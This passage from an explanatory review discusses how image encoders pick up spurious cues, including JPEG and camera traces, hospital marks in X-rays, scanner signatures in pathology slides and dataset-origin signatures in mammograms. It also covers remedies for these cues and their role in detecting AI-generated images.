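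Ramos and colleagues tested the augmentations directly by training a version of CLIP on about 15 million captioned photographs, with and without DINOv2's colour changes, greyscale and blur. With the same captions, the augmentations greatly reduced both the compression traces and their effect on object recognition. They also weakened camera traces, though less consistently. So augmentations probably explain much of the advantage of self-supervised encoders. They can't explain all of it, because SigLIP doesn't use heavy augmentations and still has weaker JPEG traces than other caption-trained encoders.

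The training data also favoured the self-supervised encoders. Nine of the 11 label-trained encoders learned from the larger version of ImageNet, where the link between compression and category is stronger. Eight of the 12 self-supervised encoders learned from the smaller version, and the other four learned from DINOv2's own collection.

The label-trained ConvNeXts carried much stronger traces than the vision transformers trained on the same images and labels, so labels alone do not determine how strong the traces are, either. One possible reason for the difference is that the ConvNeXts took larger images (384 × 384 pixels, compared with 224 × 224 for the transformers), which preserve more fine detail.

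Another experiment in the follow-up is hard to explain by correlations with labels alone. The researchers trained networks on artificial pictures of ImageNet's categories, made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. All the pictures were saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings, so compression could not predict the category. A probe still identified JPEG settings with 29.9% accuracy and sizes with 61.6%, not far below the figures for real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator imitates traces in the photographs it learned from. It is also possible that a network needs fine detail to recognise textures, and that compression and resizing change this detail whether or not they correlate with a label.

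Self-supervised training can also reward a network for using these traces, since two crops of one photograph share a camera and a compression history. The experiments with planted links tested only training with labels or captions. It would be fairer to compare DINO with a network trained on labels, using the same recompressed images and augmentations for both.

A trace that a probe can read may do little harm. With both remedies, a probe could still read the JPEG setting well above chance, but the setting's effect on object recognition was only 0.3 points. In the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet images, the traces were easiest to read in the middle layers and weakened in later ones, whereas with a strong planted link they kept getting stronger up to the last layers.

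### Detecting generated images

Sensitivity to fine traces can help detect AI-generated images, which do not come from a camera. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes an encoder that learns to predict camera settings, such as aperture and exposure time, from real photographs. A detector then flags images whose representations are unusual for a photograph.

Ramos and colleagues suspected that caption-trained encoders are good at detecting generated images for the same reason that they pick up camera traces. The follow-up tested this with its ResNet-50s. The one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged only 57.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Those trained with a planted link between compression and category did better, so learning to use compression can help with detection.

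But compression can also be a shortcut for detecting generated images. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) notes that in some test collections all the real images are JPEG files, while the generated ones are in formats that lose no detail. A detector can then succeed by recognising JPEG compression. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors learn from differences in compression and image size. Removing these differences from one widely used collection made two detectors more than 11 points better at recognising images from generators they had not trained on.

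Newer results suggest that strong detectors rely mainly on something else. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) fitted linear classifiers to fixed encoders, using a version of that collection without the compression and size biases. Averaged over ten generators, the probability that a generated image scored higher than a real one was 84.9% for OpenCLIP and 98.8% for the largest DINOv3, the self-supervised successor to DINOv2. The DINOv3 detector also stayed accurate on compressed or resized test images.

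To find out which cues the detectors used, Cozzolino and colleagues ran real photographs part of the way through an image generator, which produced near-identical copies. They then combined the coarse structure of one version with the fine detail of the other. The detectors mostly classified the combined images as real or generated according to which version supplied the coarse structure. JPEG compression mainly affects fine detail, so it is unlikely to be the main cue.

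Studies disagree about which encoders detect generated images best. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found DINOv3 better than CLIP, with 73.4% accuracy compared with 55.9% on images from ten commercial generators. In *TAP into the Patch Tokens* (2026), however, caption-trained encoders beat both DINOv2 and DINOv3 on a different benchmark. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) used a method that depends on fine detail, and CLIP did much better with it than the DINO encoders. That paper suggests that the DINO encoders' training makes them ignore small local changes, which fits the explanation based on augmentations. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that recent results favour DINOv2 and DINOv3 overall. Camera and compression traces can therefore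 explain only part of what makes an encoder a good detector.

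## Medical images: hospital marks and text in X-rays and tissue slides

Hospitals often leave more obvious marks on their images than cameras leave on photographs. Many X-rays carry printed letters or labels, and their wording and position vary between hospitals. If most of the patients without a disease come from one hospital, a network can use that hospital's printed labels to predict who doesn't have the disease.

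Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 classifier with this problem in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, summarised the results.

To imitate the start of the pandemic, when images of COVID-19 were scarce, the researchers combined two collections. The first held 2,597 X-rays that a single hospital had taken by 2015, so none showed COVID-19. The second, hosted on GitHub, held 342 X-rays with COVID-19 and 193 without, gathered from many sources. All the X-rays with COVID-19 therefore came from GitHub, while 94% of the training X-rays without it came from the single hospital.

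The encoder was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. The researchers kept it fixed and fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images, was 88.6% overall. It made no errors on the single hospital's images, but on the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it misclassified 40% of the negative images as COVID-19.

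The overall score is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that recognised only the source and called every GitHub image positive would have reached 82.1% on the same test. The 40% is 10 of only 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 23% and 59%.

### Tracing similarity to pairs of regions

To find out which cues PubMedCLIP used, Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP, a method that explains why an encoder gives two images similar representations. It measures similarity by multiplying the matching numbers in the two representations and adding up the products. It then divides this total among pairs of regions:

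1. Take one number in the first image's representation and work backwards through the network. At each layer, divide the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every region of the image has a share.
2. Repeat this for the other numbers, and for the second image.
3. For each pair of regions, one from each image, multiply their shares of the same number and add up the products over all the numbers.
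4. Draw lines between the pairs with the largest totals.

For example, suppose each representation has two numbers, and both images have the representation (3, 1). Their similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. In the first image, printed text contributes (2, 0) and the lungs contribute (1, 1). In the second, the text contributes (3, 0) and the lungs (0, 1). The pairs then account for the similarity as follows:

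| | Text in image 2 | Lungs in image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text in image 1 | 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6 | 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Lungs in image 1 | 1 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 3 | 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |

The two pieces of text supply 6 of the 10 points, so the images are similar mainly because both contain text.

In the real X-rays with COVID-19, the strongest links BiLRP found were also between printed annotations, and the method needed no record of where the images came from. The same problem can affect the classifier because its score is a weighted sum of an image's similarities to the training images. A related analysis showed that annotations in the upper right corner, where the single hospital put them, lowered the classifier's score for COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub have their annotations elsewhere, which helps explain the false positives.

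These maps show where the similarity comes from, but not how many of the errors the text caused. The two collections also differ in patients and equipment. Erasing the text and repeating the test would separate the effect of the text from these other differences.

### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues ran more direct tests on ImageNet photographs. They fitted linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. Some photographs of garbage trucks have a logo in the lower left corner, so they added a similar logo to every truck photograph in the test set. For the fish, they separated photographs with people from those without, because anglers often hold up their catch. They also reweighted the photographs with people so that no kind of fish dominated.

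Besides CLIP and SimCLR, they tested Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that also matches two altered versions of each image. All the encoders were ResNet-50s:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
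| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The logo lowered accuracy noticeably only for CLIP. Trucks mistaken for garbage trucks made up 55.1% of CLIP's errors on these images, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. When the researchers switched off the five internal features that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. This is good evidence that CLIP's response to text caused the errors. Switching off 20 features lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo.

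The fish results are harder to interpret. Kauffmann and colleagues emphasise that, on photographs with people, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR and 7.5 for Barlow Twins, but only 2.0 for the network trained with labels. However, SimCLR did equally badly on photographs without people, so people may not explain its drop. They are a more convincing explanation for Barlow Twins, which did 5.5 points worse with people than without them.

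The errors also suggest a shortcut. On photographs with people, more than 70% of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins were guesses of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels. BiLRP likewise linked the people in pairs of photographs but hardly linked the fish. The researchers suggest that a person in the middle of a photograph is usually visible in both crops, so the encoder can match the crops without learning the fish. This would be a case of the feature suppression that Chen and colleagues found in contrastive learning.

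### The learning method or the data

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come more from the learning method than from the data. The fish test gives this some support, since SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the network trained with labels all learned from ImageNet, yet the labelled network paid more attention to fish. But its labels included the kinds of fish in the test, so this difference is unsurprising. A fairer comparison would use labels for other categories.

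A test on photographs of factory products supports the claim more clearly. A simple detector looked for defects by comparing each image's pixels with those of faultless products, so it was sensitive to fine noise anywhere in the image. When the researchers switched to a smoother method of shrinking the images, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the images first largely solved the problem. But the data contributed here too, because the original, cruder shrinking method had added some of the noise.

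In the other tests, the data matter at least as much as the training method. The COVID-19 classifier learned from a collection in which source and diagnosis were strongly correlated. The link between the logo and garbage trucks also comes from ImageNet's photographs, and Kauffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained with labels relied on that link. Their experiments did not vary the method and the data separately; CLIP, for example, differs from SimCLR in both.

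The study also uses "unsupervised" broadly, to include CLIP and PubMedCLIP, which learn from captions that people wrote. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading text helps these models match pictures to captions. The X-ray and truck results therefore concern learning from captions. Only the fish test showed signs of a shortcut in encoders trained on images alone.

### Reports that do not mention the watermark

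Captions can also weaken a shortcut if they describe the disease but not the cue. Palepu and Beam (2022) tested this in a four-page workshop paper, *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*. They chose a symbol for each of five conditions. Of about 228,000 chest X-rays, they marked 81% with the symbols for the conditions the patient had, marked 9% with the symbols for the conditions the patient did not have, and left 10% without symbols.

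One ResNet-50 learned from labels for the five conditions, and another learned to match the X-rays with radiologists' reports, as CLIP matches images with captions. Palepu and Beam then trained both further on about 2,200 labelled X-rays without symbols. The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a random image with a condition gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

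| Test images | Labels, before further training | Reports, before further training | Labels, after | Reports, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.872 | 0.686 | 0.814 | 0.804 |
| Symbol on images with the condition | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.992 | 0.897 |
| Symbol on images without the condition | 0.001 | 0.165 | 0.012 | 0.648 |

Before the further training, both networks followed the symbol even when it was misleading. The network trained on reports had an AUC of 0.165, far worse than guessing, so the reports did not prevent the shortcut. This makes sense because a symbol that predicts the patient's condition also helps to predict what the report says. After the further training, the network trained on reports was right more often than not when the symbol was misleading, while the one trained on labels still followed the symbol almost every time.

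The further training also favoured the network trained on reports. Palepu and Beam gave it a new final layer trained only on images without symbols, whereas the other network kept the final layer that had learned to use them. The test used images from only about 234 patients, and the symbols were more strongly correlated with the conditions than real hospital marks usually are.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

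Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories cut, stain and scan. Methods vary between laboratories, so their slides differ slightly in colour and texture. Researchers divide the huge scans into small patches and train encoders on millions of them, usually without labels. According to the survey *A new era in computational pathology*, UNI and Prov-GigaPath used DINOv2's training method, and Phikon used the related method iBOT.

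De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested such encoders on 2,000 patches from five medical centres, with five types of cancer. They fitted linear classifiers to predict the centre and the type of cancer. They also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours and computed

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

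An index below 1 means that the representation groups the patches more by centre than by cancer. These are the results for five of the encoders, with the accuracies for Virchow2 based on a shortened version of its representation:

| Encoder | Centre predicted | Cancer type predicted | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 98.7% | 82.9% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
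| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 78.6% | 1.2 |

The linear classifiers predicted the medical centre far better than the cancer type. Part of this gap may arise because a small patch does not always show what kind of tissue it comes from, which makes cancer type harder to predict. A smaller contrastive encoder, designed to be more robust, made the centre harder to predict (69.2%), but it also did much worse on cancer type (48.6%).

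The index also counts neighbours from the same slide, which always share both the centre and the cancer type, and these push it towards 1. A newer version, part of a benchmark called PathoROB, leaves them out. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula as

SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts neighbours with the same biological class from other centres, and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. If a tumour patch has four neighbours of the first kind and one of the second, the score is 4/5 = 0.8.

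*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) used PathoROB to compare 20 encoders on data from 34 centres. BIFOLD reports that linear classifiers identified the centre with 88% to 98% accuracy. Scores on the new index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and encoders trained on more data tended to do better.

Encoders trained on both images and text were also among the most robust. Ramos and colleagues found the reverse for camera and compression traces in everyday photographs. One likely reason for the difference is that text about tissue describes the disease and rarely mentions the scanner.

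Kömen and colleagues argue that self-supervised training captures technical differences because it is designed to capture any difference between images. This is plausible, since two crops of one slide share the same stain. But these studies did not include matching encoders trained on labels, so they cannot show whether labels would weaken the signature.

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, scanned the same slices of bowel tissue on five scanners. They fitted a linear classifier to one set of patients and tested it on another. It identified the scanner at least 98.6% of the time with each of eight encoders. Because every scanner was used on the same slices, differences between patients cannot explain this part of the signature.

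### Effects on diagnosis

The signature can cause serious errors. In one of BIFOLD's examples, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

De Jong and colleagues looked for the same effect in a nearest-neighbour classifier. When it predicted the wrong cancer type for a patch, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They used two types of cancer with data from all five centres, so about 20% of these neighbours would be expected to come from the patch's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from that centre. Linear classifiers tended to misclassify the same patches, but this is weaker evidence because those patches may be hard to classify.

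Henriksen and colleagues trained models to predict how patients with bowel cancer would fare, then applied them to several slides from each patient. The slides came from different scanners, and some also differed in laboratory and tissue thickness. For two slides from the same patient, the predictions agreed about 80% of the time with the encoder Hibou-L, 86% with Phikon-v2, and 90% to 93% with the other six encoders. For some patients, then, the prediction depended on how a laboratory had prepared or scanned the tissue.

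*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours and found that several, including UNI2 and Virchow, were encouragingly robust. These models did particularly well when the training data included a few slides with different stains.

### Attempts to remove the signature

One remedy standardises slide colours, and another shifts the representations to reduce differences between centres. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections reduced errors considerably but did not eliminate them. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, instead added a small network trained to remove information about the hospital from the representations, similar to the adversarial layer for compression traces. This reduced the hospital signature and largely preserved accuracy in classifying disease.

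Henriksen and colleagues changed how the classifier is trained without changing the encoder beneath it. They added one penalty that pulls together representations of the same tissue from different scanners and pushes apart those of different patients, and another for differences between the final predictions. Agreement between slides rose above 95% for six of the eight encoders.

Accuracy also improved in a second task, predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73 and agreement from 83% to 97%. But accuracy fell when the penalties were too strong, and training requires scans of the same tissue from at least two scanners.

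Other researchers retrain the encoder itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average PathoROB score of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 and found no loss in performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also improved every encoder it tested, and most scores approached 0.9. In one of its datasets, though, nearest neighbours shared a biological class slightly less often after fine-tuning.

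De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the hospital signature cleanly after training. Hospitals treat different patients, so the hospital often correlates with the disease, and removing all information about the hospital can also remove some about the disease. The same problem arose in the bird example, where the clusters had to be independent of the background.

### Mammograms from three sources

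Very few breast screening images show cancer, so researchers have a strong reason to combine collections. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra cases from elsewhere help. Their main collection came from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. The extra cases came from an American collection of scanned films and a Chinese collection of digital images, neither of which contained normal exams.

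The researchers used a frozen encoder pretrained on mammograms and their reports. They cropped printed labels and background out of all the images and adjusted each image to the same brightness range. A linear classifier could still identify where the images came from almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.9998.

They then fitted classifiers to detect suspicious exams and tested them on Newfoundland's images:

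| Training images | AUC | Suspicious images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% |
| With Chinese cases added | 0.644 | 55% |
| With American cases added | 0.640 | 55% |
| With both added | 0.620 | 53% |

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to detect the source instead of the disease. Every added image was positive for cancer, so any sign of a foreign source predicted cancer in training. This cue would not help on a test with only local images.

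However, another of their results does not fit this explanation. When they added Chinese cancers to the test as well, the overall AUC was only 0.653. A classifier that detected the source should have found these cancers almost perfectly. If it ranked all the Chinese cases above the normal images and did no better than before on the local ones, the Chinese cases could have made up only about 3% of the positive test images. The real share was probably much higher, because the collection is large.

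The drop in accuracy may therefore have another cause. The researchers kept the version of each classifier that scored best on a validation set. If that set contained only local images, they may have kept a version from early in training, before the classifier had learned much about either the source or the disease.
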